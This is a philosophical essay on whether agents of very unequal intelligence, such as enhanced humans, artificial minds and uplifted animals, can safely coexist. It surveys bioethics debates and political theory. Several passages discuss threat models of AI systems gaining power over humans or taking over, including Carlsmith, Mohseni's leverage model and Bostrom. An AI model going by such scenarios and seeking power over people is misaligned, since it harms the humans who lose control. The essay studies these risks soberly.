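# Should agents of very different intelligence exist together, and can it be avoided?

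## What the two views claim

Philosophers, bioethicists and computer scientists disagree about whether agents of very different intelligence can safely live together. The disagreement appears in research on both artificial intelligence (AI) and human enhancement, which means raising a person's capacities beyond the normal human range with drugs, genes, devices or other technology. Some writers hold that a wide spread of intelligence is dangerous and that people should avoid creating it. Others hold that technological progress will create such a spread whatever anyone prefers. The first claim is about what is desirable and the second is about what will happen, but people easily mistake a reply to one for a reply to the other.

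In a hypothetical country, all citizens live under the same constitution and courts, and each has one vote. Most are ordinary humans. Some are enhanced humans, whose brain implants let them learn a profession in a week, and the rest are artificial minds that run on computers and can read every statute and ruling in the country in an afternoon. All of them may own land, sign contracts, sue one another and stand for office. After fifty years, nobody has broken the law, but the enhanced humans and the artificial minds own most of the land, win most of the lawsuits and draft nearly all the legislation. Ordinary humans still have the most votes, and some of them wonder whether to ban implants and switch off the artificial minds while they still can. Some enhanced humans wonder why they should obey a majority that cannot understand the bills it votes on.

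A real country of this sort might have stranger citizens. Melanie Swan, then at the New School for Social Research, listed some in *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence* (2015), written for the website Edge. Her list included unenhanced humans, humans with drugs or brain-computer interfaces, simulations of the neocortex, uploaded "mind files", corporations, and many forms of AI, including organisations that run as code on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). She wrote only that there "could be" such beings, not that there will be. She also noted that one law might not mean the same thing to all of them, because a contract in code always executes, even if conditions have changed, whereas human parties can choose whether to comply.

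Swan's remedy is to treat all entities equally and run important transactions over networks that check them independently, so that the parties need to understand only the code, not each other. This could help strangers trust each other, but it helps much less if one party reads code far better than the other, as would be the case for ordinary humans in the imagined country.

### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situations. A program that can only play superb chess has little of it, while a person who can run a farm, settle a quarrel and learn a new language has a lot. Because intelligence has several dimensions, some comparisons have no answer, such as whether a crow is smarter than an octopus. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the word more narrowly, for a cluster of abilities such as planning, learning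 and communicating, but his reply to this worry also applies here. He notes that many things make one house better than another, but a mansion can still be preferable to a shack, and the gaps between the very unequal minds discussed here are similarly large.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and it is distinct from intelligence. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, compares a highly intelligent robot that cannot feel pain with an unintelligent animal that can, and only the animal is sentient. Nobody has established that any present AI system is sentient. In Next Big Idea Club's *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo is confident that other mammals and birds feel, but considers it an open question whether chatbots and robots do. He adds that philosophers disagree about whether a being must be sentient to matter, since some think that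 having goals or being alive is enough. Elsewhere, Fischer and Sebo suggest that enormous numbers of beings who matter morally, some made of flesh and others of silicon, could soon exist side by side.

An artificial mind that felt nothing could still come to own most of the country, so uncertainty about sentience matters less to the danger than one might expect. But sentience may decide whether the mind's neighbours would wrong it by switching it off.

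Power is the ability to get one's way against resistance. A professor facing a mugger with a knife may be more intelligent than the mugger but, for the moment, has less power. Intelligence is one source of power, and others include numbers, wealth, weapons and organisation.

Near-parity is a state in which no agent or group greatly exceeds the others in intelligence and power. A village of farmers with similar intelligence and property comes close. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses a less strict condition for a "Leviathan", a body of many AI agents that pool their power to keep order. It requires only that no one agent be stronger than the rest combined. For example, a hundred ordinary members acting together could restrain one who is ten times as strong as any of them. So order might survive a lot of inequality, and peace may not require near-parity.

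Diversity of level means that some agents are more intelligent than others, as when one citizen learns medicine in a week and a neighbour needs six years. Diversity of kind means that agents think in different ways. In Gizmodo's *Should we upgrade the intelligence of animals?*, the novelist David Brin imagines dolphin philosophers and bonobo therapists whose intelligence humans have raised, or "uplifted". They could match human philosophers and therapists in ability and still think quite differently. Swan expects machines to differ in kind because they have no evolutionary history of competing for resources, status and mates, or not in the same way.

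A large enough difference in intelligence might become a difference in kind of mind. *The Two-Fold Ethical Challenge in the Use of Neural Electrical Modulation* describes scenarios in which "superhumans" split off into groups with their own temperaments and interests, though it calls these scenarios unrealistic given present knowledge. Unless that happens, near-parity rules out only large differences in intelligence. It allows any number of ways of thinking, so praise for a world with many kinds of mind is not an objection to it.

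### The case against large gaps

Put as an argument, the fear goes like this:

1. A large gap in intelligence tends to become a large gap in power.
2. A large gap in power makes relations unstable, meaning that they run a high risk of breaking down into violence, subjugation or the removal of rights.
3. So people should avoid creating large gaps in intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. Someone could accept both and still think that the cures and inventions of much cleverer agents are worth the risk, or that good institutions would reduce the risk with less sacrifice than holding anyone back. The argument also needs the premise that the instability outweighs the benefits and that no better remedy exists. Much of the disagreement is about this premise.

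Humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because of their minds more than their muscles, and this comparison is often used to argue that intelligence brings power. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. A lone human without education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology must explain part of human dominance. Humans will also control many aspects of how they build new agents, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution. Carlsmith still thinks it is dangerous to create agents much more intelligent than humans, whether biological or machine.

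On the step from power to instability, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group. It compares AI to an invasive species, because developers design AI systems to do what humans do and thus to occupy the same niche. It prefers this to the more hopeful analogy of predator and prey, in which the predator would starve if it wiped out its prey.

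The two analogies differ in whether the strong need the weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a formal model around that difference, in which humans remain at least as well off as they were before AI only if they have leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. Humans have leverage if they supply something the AI depends on, or if they can inflict losses that are large relative to what the AI can produce. A very capable AI that still depended heavily on human labour could strike a bargain that benefits both sides, so the gap in capability is not harmful by itself. It is harmful if it reduces human leverage, which Mohseni assumes it will. The paper defends this assumption but does not derive it.

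Mohseni also uses "unstable" in a milder sense, to mean that the relationship stops benefiting both parties. A peaceful bargain can still leave humans worse off than if they had never met the AI. So even if he is right, violence or subjugation need not follow. His model only requires AI systems to act as if they pursue goals, whatever goes on inside them, so the argument would hold for machines that feel nothing.

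Ordinary humans could also lose rights without violence. Most people think ordinary adults are entitled to run democratic institutions, even though some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand them and the law bars children from taking part. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that "superenhanced" beings, capable of far more sophisticated politics, would likewise be entitled to run institutions that ordinary humans could not understand or were barred from.

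The near-parity principle holds that agents should stay close in intelligence because large gaps are unstable. No bioethicist seems to have stated it outright, but it combines several narrower claims. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wrote about violence between humans and posthumans (beings, usually descended from humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human), and Daniel Wikler wrote about the civil liberties of people who remain unenhanced. The philosopher Nicholas Agar wrote about trust in *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters with the bioethicist James Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Agar says all is well if humans and posthumans treat each other as moral equals, but they may respond to "power differentials" as people always have. He compares relying on moral equality to leaving a pile of money on a street corner with your name on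 it, which is enough to mark the money as yours but less wise than using a bank.

Robert Sparrow, another bioethicist, argues in *The perils of post persons* that beings with a higher moral status than humans (a stronger claim to have their interests count) would probably not respect human rights. He bases this on how humans abuse animals to which they assign a lower status.

Dvorsky (2021) comes closest to explicitly demanding parity. In *All Together Now*, a monograph he wrote in 2006, he argues that humans ought to uplift great apes, dolphins and other highly sapient animals until they live alongside humans as "intellectual and social equals". He warns that animals would otherwise be open to abuse, such as being engineered as contented slaves. Hughes raised a similar idea in an interview with Vice, where he asked whether humans owe neighbouring species enough cognition to end their "custodial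 relationship" with humanity. Both men worry about what the strong do to the weak, rather than about instability, and would close the gap by raising the weak. Dvorsky doesn't want anyone to stop at the human level, and he looks forward to minds that are no longer biological.

### The prediction

The rival claim is a forecast that technological progress will produce agents at many levels of intelligence and that no one will be able to prevent it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard and the biologist Michael Levin have each made some version of it. Levin's Noema essay, *The Space Of Possible Minds*, describes humans and today's AIs as two data points on a spectrum of intelligent beings that will only become "vaster and more complex".

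One argument for the forecast relies on a general law of progress. Dvorsky quotes Steven Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." Even if that is true, the forecast also requires that improvement be uneven. If every mind improved at the same rate, the gaps would stay as they were, and Dvorsky himself foresees "a convergence of intelligences" in which it hardly matters who descends from apes and who from elephants.

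*Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts* gives a reason to expect that. Time and resources are finite, so people will not all get access to enhancement at once, and those who already have advantages will probably gain more of them quickly. This is hard to deny, but it only concerns access. It makes some inequality very likely, though perhaps no more than phones or university places have brought, and it doesn't show that anyone will become as far above ordinary humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

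Machines are the most likely source of gaps that large, because they aren't bound by the brain's limits on size, speed and energy. Carlsmith thinks humans will probably become able to build agents that rival or exceed human intelligence, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". If a deliberate choice could prevent this, it is not strictly inevitable, and the forecast assumes that nobody will make that choice or that it won't last.

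### How the two views combine

One claim is about value and the other is about the future, so both can be true, both can be false, or either can be true alone. Each of these four positions, or something close to it, has a defender.

*Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts* comes closest to accepting both claims. It calls unequal access inevitable and also "*prima facie* unjust", meaning unjust unless something outweighs the injustice. However, it objects to unfairness and doesn't mention violence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats the gap as dangerous but avoidable, because humans can choose not to build superintelligent agents, or can first find a way to make them safe by design. The second option would remove the danger but leave the gap, so the paper does not defend near-parity as such.

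In his essay, Levin welcomes the diversity he forecasts, which he says will shatter "untenable old narratives" of what humans are. Much of the diversity he celebrates is in kinds of agents rather than levels of intelligence, so someone who wants agents to be nearly equal in intelligence could celebrate it too.

Hughes accepts neither claim. In his letter he grants that differences in biology and ability strain social solidarity, but says the Enlightenment ideal is solidarity among citizens whatever their biology. He treats the gap as a matter of policy. If only the rich can enhance themselves, he thinks societies should widen access, as they did with literacy. He also favors a restriction that most enthusiasts for enhancement would leave out. He doubts that posthumans should be free to remove all fellow-feeling for mere humans from their own minds, so he would limit their character but not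 their intelligence. This fits rather well with Mohseni's finding that care can substitute for lost leverage.

Even if agents of very different intelligence will inevitably exist together, it does not follow that they should. Earthquakes in Japan are inevitable, for example, but that does not make them good. Dvorsky believes in a long trend toward greater intelligence, but he says that a tendency towards uplift "does not imply that it is good or right" and argues for uplift on other grounds.

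If large gaps in intelligence are inevitable, the case against them is weaker in one respect, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible and so nobody can have a duty to avoid them. There can still be a duty to keep the gaps smaller or to slow their growth. Similarly, a city that will never eliminate road deaths can still aim for zero, and ten deaths are better than fifty. Agar takes roughly this attitude to Hughes's ideal of solidarity, which he thinks is worth striving for but unwise to count on.

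An unreachable aim can also mislead. The Prindle Institute notes that people can agree on what a just society looks like and still find it hard to choose the steps toward it. In the imagined country, the enhanced humans may be the only citizens able to check what the artificial minds are doing. A ban on implants could therefore leave ordinary humans to face the country's largest intelligence gap without help, even though it would look like progress toward near-parity because it brought the enhanced back level with their neighbours.

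## The bioethicists' case against a large gap among people

The bans that bioethicists have proposed mostly concern genes rather than implants. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty against human cloning and against any deliberate genetic change that a child would pass on. Nobody had yet produced a cloned or genetically edited child. One of their reasons for the treaty is that humans and posthumans might try to exterminate each other.

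The philosopher Daniel Wikler has a different worry, which doesn't depend on hatred or fear. He thinks a cleverer majority could take away ordinary people's liberties for their own protection, and could justify this the way present societies justify guardianship. The two arguments need separate treatment because a reply that defeats one may not address the other.

### How the violence would start

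Annas and colleagues say that this argument had received less attention than their others, and they state it in about a paragraph. Its steps are as follows:

1. Once cloning works, people will try to modify the cloned nucleus to get "better" children, not just copies.
2. If they succeed, a new species or subspecies of humans will emerge.
3. The new species will probably regard ordinary humans as inferior, "even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter".
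4. Ordinary humans may see the posthumans as a threat and, if they can, kill them first.
5. Since genocide is a predictable possibility, an international treaty should ban the experiments that could lead to it.

None of these steps mentions intelligence. "Better" could mean healthier or more beautiful, and the second step is only about species. The third could be about intelligence or species, because posthumans might despise ordinary humans for being slow or for being a different kind of creature. Annas and colleagues emphasize species because they hold that membership of the human species is central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights.

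But contempt is dangerous only in people who can act on it. Posthumans who differed from other people only in never getting cancer would not be able to enslave anyone. This becomes an argument about unequal intelligence only if the "better" children would be better at the things that win conflicts, such as planning, persuading and inventing weapons, which is quite plausible. The biologist Lee Silver, whose forecast Annas and colleagues partly rely on, expects parents to buy genetic advantages for the same reason they now buy early schooling, until humanity divides into the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

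In the 2002 article, posthumans attack out of contempt and ordinary humans attack out of fear. Hughes, in *Beyond The Human Race*, attributes to Annas a passage in which the posthumans enslave or slaughter people "preemptively". If both sides fear a first strike, two groups of fairly decent people could end up at war without either thinking the other savage. Such a war doesn't require separate species or even a large gap in intelligence, only two groups that can badly hurt each other and cannot trust each other. A very large gap might remove one side's motive, since beings far beyond the reach of human weapons would have little reason to strike first.

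The argument also has a problem of timing, because the first genetically enhanced people would be babies. For twenty years or so, ordinary humans would command every army and run every court, so they could strike long before the posthumans could threaten them. Bargaining theorists have modelled this temptation to attack a rising rival while one still can. The first victims of such a conflict would therefore probably be the edited children. The draft treaty's preamble partly acknowledges this risk by expressing concern that people with altered characteristics might themselves suffer unequal treatment or lose their human rights.

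The steps are also heavily hedged. Posthumans will "likely" despise ordinary humans, who "may" strike "if they can". From this Annas and colleagues conclude that there is a "predictable potential for genocide", which they say makes the genetic engineer a potential bioterrorist. The steps show only that genocide could happen. This doesn't defeat the argument, since even a small chance of genocide is worth a lot of effort to avoid, but deciding on a ban then requires comparing the danger with what the ban would give up.

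Annas and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which in their version requires whoever proposes a risky activity to show that it is more likely to do good than harm. They think the only way to shift the burden of proof onto proponents is to outlaw the activity first, so that they have to get the law changed before they proceed.

### The proposed treaty

The draft is called the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, and it came out of a conference at Boston University in September 2001. Its preamble bases human rights on "our common humanity". It declares that no individual, nation or corporation has the moral or legal warrant to alter the species, and that creating a new species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". Six short articles follow:

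| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | States must prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy, or any other form of gestation, with embryos or reproductive cells that carry an intentional inheritable modification. |
| 2 | States must prohibit anyone from starting one by cloning. |
| 3 | States must oversee fertility clinics and other facilities that use human gametes or embryos, and hold them to standards of consent, safety and ethics. |
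| 4 | A conference of the parties and a secretariat oversee the convention. |
| 5 | No state may join with reservations. |
| 6 | Definitions, including a broad one of "embryo". |

Under the first two articles, states must take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws. Annas and colleagues admit that monitoring and enforcement are probably the hardest part and leave the details open. They want broadly representative bodies that can publicly denounce violators. They also want two new international crimes: starting a pregnancy to create a clone, and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They would like the International Criminal Court to try these crimes but doubt that this is possible soon. An earlier draft listed further measures for countries to consider, such as bans on gestation outside the body and on patents for human genes.

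The treaty would work badly as a limit on gaps in intelligence. It would stop doctors from editing the gene for Huntington's disease out of an embryo, even though the child would be no cleverer than anyone else. The implants in the imagined country would remain legal, because nobody inherits an implant, and so would the artificial minds. The treaty was meant to preserve a species, so this is not a fault given its purpose. But anyone who uses the bioethicists' argument about violence to defend near-parity would need a different treaty.

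Annas and colleagues also give reasons for the treaty that don't depend on the prediction of genocide. They argue that cloning and editing would require dangerous experiments on women and children, that a clone would lose the right to an "open future", and that choosing a child's whole genome would lead to a new eugenics. They consider the safety problem enough to justify the treaty by itself. They add that a change to the species should be a democratic decision by a body that represents everyone on the planet, and the only candidate they see is the United Nations. If editing became safe, the safety argument would no longer apply, but the argument from violence would, if anything, get stronger, because many more people would use the technology.

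In a footnote, Annas and colleagues dismiss as "pie in the sky" the idea that everybody could have the enhancements, so that nobody would be left behind. They point out that fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care at the time, and that more than forty million Americans had no health insurance. They don't think it reasonable even to discuss equal access to genetic alterations until everyone has a right to the medicine that already exists. This is a good reason to expect that enhancement would spread unevenly, but not much reason to expect slaughter, since unequal access to health insurance has not so far led the insured to regard the uninsured as savages.

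### Would there be a second species?

Enhanced people would probably not become a separate species, at least not by accident. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, asks how much genetic change that would take. Two randomly chosen humans differ at about three million of the "letters" in their DNA, or roughly one in every thousand. A human and a Neanderthal would differ at about three in every thousand. Kornienko sets a generously low threshold for a new species, two in a thousand or about six million letters, and still thinks that parents who wanted to improve their children would come nowhere near it.

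The need for reproductive isolation is a bigger obstacle to forming a new human species than the number of differences. New species usually form only when something stops two groups from having children together. Distance can do this, but human populations lived on separate continents for many thousands of years without becoming separate species. Kornienko offers as a guess that physical separation might take a thousand years to produce a new species, even if editing greatly accelerated evolution.

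Kornienko does find one worrying precedent. Some finches in the Galápagos moved to another island and bred with the local birds, and their offspring had such large beaks that the locals would not mate with them. The hybrids became isolated within two generations. Enhanced people might similarly find ordinary people so dull and plain that they never married any. Kornienko accepts that this could happen but doesn't expect the separation to be strict, because some people would always marry outside their group.

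Parents or governments could also deliberately make the two groups unable to have children together, for instance by changing the genes that let a sperm recognise an egg. But this wouldn't benefit the child, and it would reduce the number of people with whom he or she could have a family. Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian state with control over reproduction could bring about such a separation.

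Enhanced people would also differ from one another. Some parents would want a musician and others an athlete, and some would want a child tough enough for Wall Street and others a kind one. Bostrom had made a similar point against Annas and colleagues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He expects a continuum of differently modified people that overlaps with the range of unmodified people, and he thinks a pact of "the enhanced" against "the naturals" is much less likely.

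Together, these replies seriously weaken the second step of the violence argument, but they do less to answer the worry about unequal intelligence. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, accepts for the sake of argument that most people would fall in the middle of a smooth curve, with refusers at one end and enthusiasts at the other. He notes that the curve would still get wider each time a new enhancement arrived and some people took it. Two people at opposite ends could be extremely far apart even with no sharp line between them.

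People can divide each other into groups even by a trait that varies continuously. Skin colour does, and people have killed and enslaved each other over it. Kornienko concedes that the public might see enhanced people as a separate species even if they biologically aren't, as racists have done with other groups of humans, and that this could lead to discrimination against them. So the third and fourth steps can hold without the second, because people can hate and fear a group they believe is separate even if it isn't genetically distinct.

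Hughes calls people "human-racists" if they think that clear boundaries define humanness and that nobody may cross them, and he counts Annas and Andrews among them. He asks which genes they mean to defend. He says they surely don't mean the ones for upright posture or lack of fur, because no one would deny citizenship to a child of human parents who lacked them. The boundary isn't ancient either, since the ancestors of many living people had children with Neanderthals. Hughes compares people who worry about "posthumans" to a sixteenth-century peasant worrying about the scary powers of "post-monarchists". People today are post-monarchists, but they don't think of themselves that way and they quarrel about other things. He admits that transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, have encouraged the mistake by talking so much about posthumans.

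This is a persuasive objection to resting human rights on a genome, but it somewhat supports the prediction of violence. If many people are human-racists, an attack on the enhanced becomes more likely, for the same reason that racism makes ordinary pogroms more likely. The fourth step of Annas and colleagues' argument requires only that human-racism be common, not that it be right or rational. Hughes can fairly say that calling species-altering genetic engineering a potential weapon of mass destruction is likely to make human-racism common.

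### Would the two groups fight?

Bostrom agrees that a human society always runs some risk that one group will decide another is fit for slavery or slaughter. But he says that modern societies have laws, courts and police to prevent this, and that these work even though citizens have very unequal abilities. Weak and sickly people live beside athletes, and people with severe intellectual disabilities live beside physicists. Adding some enhanced people, he writes, "would not need to rip society apart". He observes that the tallest ninety per cent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest ten per cent but don't, which shows that the power to exterminate a group isn't enough to make it happen.

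Bostrom's example of height is a good one, but it proves a bit less than he wants. Tall people don't see themselves as a group, live apart or vote as a bloc, and they can have short children. Short people may be safe because few people care to organise around height, and it remains to be seen whether the same would be true of enhancement. The example also leaves out who controls the courts. In the imagined country, ordinary humans would depend for protection on institutions run mostly by others. That might be acceptable, since children also depend on such institutions and most of them do fairly well in decent countries, though not as the equals of adults.

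Kornienko argues that enhanced people would be unlikely to form a hostile movement. Academic mathematicians reason far better than the average person and meet often, but they have never tried to subjugate anybody, and neither have professional basketball players. Present-day supremacist movements draw disproportionately on people with little education, money or status, so ability does not seem to lead to supremacism.

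This argument has some merit, but mathematicians are a weak test of it. Other people pay their salaries, most of their children are not mathematicians, and being better at mathematics rarely wins wars. The link between supremacism and low status may also be recent. The planters who defended American slavery were among the richest and best-educated people in the country, and they had a great deal to gain from their theory. Kornienko's evidence shows that great ability doesn't by itself produce contempt, but it doesn't cover cases where an able group also profits from subjecting the others.

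Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, think that some biomedical enhancements could help hold a society together by strengthening tolerance and the willingness to reason with opponents. They compare enhancement to schooling, which benefits people besides the pupil because educated citizens tend to make democracy work better. This answers critics who expect enhancement as such to destroy social solidarity. But their argument depends on enhancing a wide range of traits. They concede in passing that the worry about solidarity would be justified if the only enhancements were cognitive, so their argument does not defend a society whose members differ only in intelligence.

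Bostrom concedes more about a being whose enhanced capacities would let it, or a small group like it, take over the planet. He says that whoever created such a being would have an obligation to make sure beforehand that it had humane inclinations, and he doesn't claim that laws and institutions would cope. He gives superintelligent machines as the case that might raise the problem within a few decades. This seems right. The appeal to institutions fails once one agent is stronger than all the others together, because police and courts can't restrain it and safety depends on its character.

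The prediction of violence is much weaker than Annas and colleagues make it sound if the enhanced are just very able people scattered through a population. It is somewhat more plausible if the enhanced become a recognisable, self-perpetuating class, which they could do without becoming a new species, or if a few of them become strong enough to ignore everyone else.

### Losing liberties to well-meaning people

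Wikler's argument doesn't assume that anyone acts with malice. He published it in the 2009 book *Human Enhancement*, in a chapter subtitled with the question of whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. That question is very close to whether the near-parity principle is true. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the next chapter, quoted long passages from Wikler's on his blog.

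*Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes Wikler, who starts from the observation that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities get along well on certain farms and do not seem dull to themselves there, but suddenly become incompetent when they move to the city. Their minds have not changed, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. They now need supervision, and society takes away some of their rights to protect them from a dangerous environment. Humane governments leave them as much freedom as is consistent with preventing serious harm, but nobody supposes that they have a natural right to veto every arrangement that puts less talented people at a disadvantage.

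Wikler then supposes that some people, but not all, become much more intelligent. He asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to deprive everyone else of rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes."

For example, Ana, an ordinary adult, rents a flat on an eight-page lease. She skimmed some of the clauses, but she knows what she owes and when she can leave, and no court would say she needs a guardian. Her neighbour Tom has an intellectual disability and can't follow what a lease commits him to. A court has appointed someone to approve his contracts, because he could lose his home if he signed a bad one.

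Decades later, most people are enhanced and find the old leases wasteful. The new ones recalculate the rent every hour and let tenants swap their rights to heating, notice or renewal for discounts. Enhanced tenants keep track of all this while they make breakfast, and it saves them money. Ana signs one without noticing that she has traded away her right to stay, and she loses her flat. Thousands of other unenhanced people make similar mistakes. Upset by this, the legislature requires anyone who fails a test on the new leases to have a guardian sign for them. Ana is as clever as she was at forty, but she fails. The court's reasons about Tom now apply to her, since she can't understand the agreement and the harm would be serious and hard to undo.

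No one in this story is cruel, which in some ways makes it more disturbing than the story about genocide. It is also easier to believe, because what societies demand of people already changes without implants. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* observes that advanced societies seem to require ever more cognitive capacity. A farmhand who could not read had few problems in a village in 1700 but would have many now. Wikler's first premise, that competence is relative to what a society demands, therefore looks sound, at least for practical tasks such as reading.

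Wikler's second premise is weaker. He is right that nobody has a right against every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented, since almost any arrangement disadvantages somebody, but people could still have a right against some of them. The legislature could have required landlords to offer a simple lease as well, or made it impossible to trade away the right to stay in one's home. Consumer law in many countries already cancels certain unfair terms no matter who signed them, which restrains the seller instead of putting the buyer under supervision. Enhanced tenants would lose a little money under such a rule, but it's hard to see why their discounts should count for more than Ana's standing as an adult.

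The choice gets harder as keeping things simple means giving up more. Suppose that only enhanced people could run a power grid that gave everyone cheap and clean electricity. Keeping the grid simple enough for Ana to operate would leave everyone worse off, including Ana. But barring her from the control room would be no great loss of liberty, just as it is no great loss that most people may not fly airliners. Wikler's argument has force in the cases between these two, where the complicated arrangement is very valuable but also affects everyone's private life. Medical decisions might be like this, and perhaps voting.

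Wikler also assumes that the enhanced are the majority, or at least that they decide how society is arranged. Annas and colleagues' argument requires ordinary humans to be strong enough to consider striking first. The two dangers therefore arise in different periods or different countries. Early on, a few enhanced people would have more to fear from their neighbours than their neighbours would from them, while Wikler's problem arises after the enhanced have peacefully become dominant.

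Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, answers Wikler on behalf of classical liberalism, the tradition that gives priority to individual liberty. He accepts that this tradition lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but denies that it lets enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. He starts from liberals' long-standing distrust of such restrictions. As Cholbi (2016) summarises John Stuart Mill, others may interfere with a person's liberty of action to prevent harm to other people, but not for the person's own good.

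Gentzel's distinction is easiest to defend if competence is treated as a threshold. Someone who can understand reasons, weigh them and stick to a decision is above it, and being further above it gives no one authority over others. A chess grandmaster, for example, has no right to run an average player's life. On this view, Ana was competent at forty and still is, while Tom's case was always different.

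This protects her from a general loss of rights, but it is less clear that it protects her from the guardian who signs her lease. Law and medicine often judge competence one decision at a time, and Bognar gives a standard account on which an autonomous choice must come from a competent person, be voluntary, and rest on an adequate understanding of the relevant information. Ana satisfies the first two conditions, but she doesn't understand the lease. A liberal could consistently say that she keeps her rights to vote, practice her religion, marry and speak freely, but still needs help with contracts. That conclusion is much narrower than the one Wikler announces. But in a society built for other people, the list of exceptions could grow so long that Ana would be unable to use most of the rights she still holds.

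In his own paper, Bognar imagines a decent liberal state that offers safe enhancements to everyone. Many citizens refuse them out of distrust, as many people refused COVID-19 vaccines. The refusers and their descendants fall behind and form a large underclass, but Bognar sees no reason they could not keep the same civil liberties and political rights as everyone else. Many countries already have large inequalities in health without similar inequalities in rights. He adds that the state would be impermissibly paternalistic if it treated people as incompetent because they refuse enhancement.

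Bognar's arguments do not fully answer Wikler, though. The officials Bognar describes question whether people are competent to refuse an enhancement, but Wikler is concerned with whether those who refuse can competently live in the city that the others have built. Bognar says that unequal ability need not affect legal equality as long as people can take part in social and political life, and Ana is losing that ability. He also acknowledges that his own liberal tradition reaches a stalemate here. Under some leading liberal theories, a disadvantage that people freely chose is not unjust. Other liberals would object that one group will end up dominating the other, but preventing this would require the state to restrict enhancements that many citizens reasonably want.

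Hanson uses Wikler's argument to test paternalists, asking whether people who think their superior minds entitle them to run others' lives would let people with far better minds run theirs. Someone who says no can reject Wikler's conclusion, but should then probably reconsider how readily courts take decisions away from people like Tom. Wikler seems to see this himself, since he asks whether self-appointed guardians really deserve suspicion, "or do the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet?"

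### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that enhancement could undermine the reason for having equal rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that the political equality in the American Declaration of Independence rests on the fact of natural human equality. Thomas Jefferson wrote near the end of his life that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama asks what will happen to political rights once biotechnology can, in effect, breed some people with saddles and others with spurs. Rather than a total ban, he wants national and, if necessary, international regulators to distinguish good uses of the technology from bad ones.

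Fukuyama's argument in his essay *Transhumanism* doesn't support the near-parity principle. He says that equal rights depend on the belief in a shared human essence "that dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence". By his account, a gap in intelligence doesn't threaten equality as long as the essence stays the same, and people of very different intelligence already have equal rights. He fears that biotechnology will change the essence, which could happen without making anyone more intelligent, for example by removing people's capacity for love or fear.

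Intelligence might still matter to his argument, because he says that common humanity allows every human being to potentially communicate, and enter into a moral relationship, with every other. A wide enough gap could make that impossible. Hughes replies that no one has proposed creating posthumans who could not communicate and form moral relationships with humans, and that few such beings appear even in science fiction. That is probably correct, and it shows that very unequal minds could be on good moral terms, but it leaves open whether they would be equals. Adults talk to six-year-olds and have moral relationships with them, but don't let them vote.

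Bostrom argues that admitting posthumans to the circle of moral equals need not push anyone else out. In his reading, Fukuyama seems to assume that the circle has a fixed size, but history doesn't support that. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and Bostrom sees no reason why they could not include posthumans too. He thinks posthumans could have dignity in both of its main senses, as a right to basic respect and as a kind of excellence.

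The extension of citizenship to women and Africans is an encouraging precedent, but not as close as it looks. *Humanism for personhood*, an essay from IEET, the institute that Hughes has directed, recalls that campaigners argued these groups had the same capacities for thought and feeling as white men, and therefore the same right to citizenship. That premise was true, but it would be false of humans and posthumans, at least about thought. Ordinary humans would also be hoping that stronger beings would continue to include them, instead of deciding whether to include others. They would need an argument for equal rights that does not rely on equal ability.

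## Whether equal standing depends on equal ability

An old tradition in political philosophy holds that justice depends on a rough equality of power, which suggests that there may be no such argument. If the tradition is right, ordinary humans who fell far behind would lose both their safety and any ground for calling their treatment unjust.

### Justice among rough equals

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes says that nature has made people equal, mostly in the sense that even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or with the help of others. He thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains at about the same rate. He adds, half joking, that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign that it is evenly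 distributed.

Some citizens of the imagined country would not fit this description. Nobody can stab an artificial mind in its sleep, and one that reads every ruling in an afternoon gains experience much faster than its neighbours.

Hobbes thinks that equality leads to conflict, though. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they compete, come to distrust each other, and fight until they set up a ruler strong enough to frighten them all. Equality also makes them willing to accept a ruler, since none of them can expect to win the war. This only partly supports the near-parity principle, because Hobbes thinks near-parity is extremely unstable without a government.

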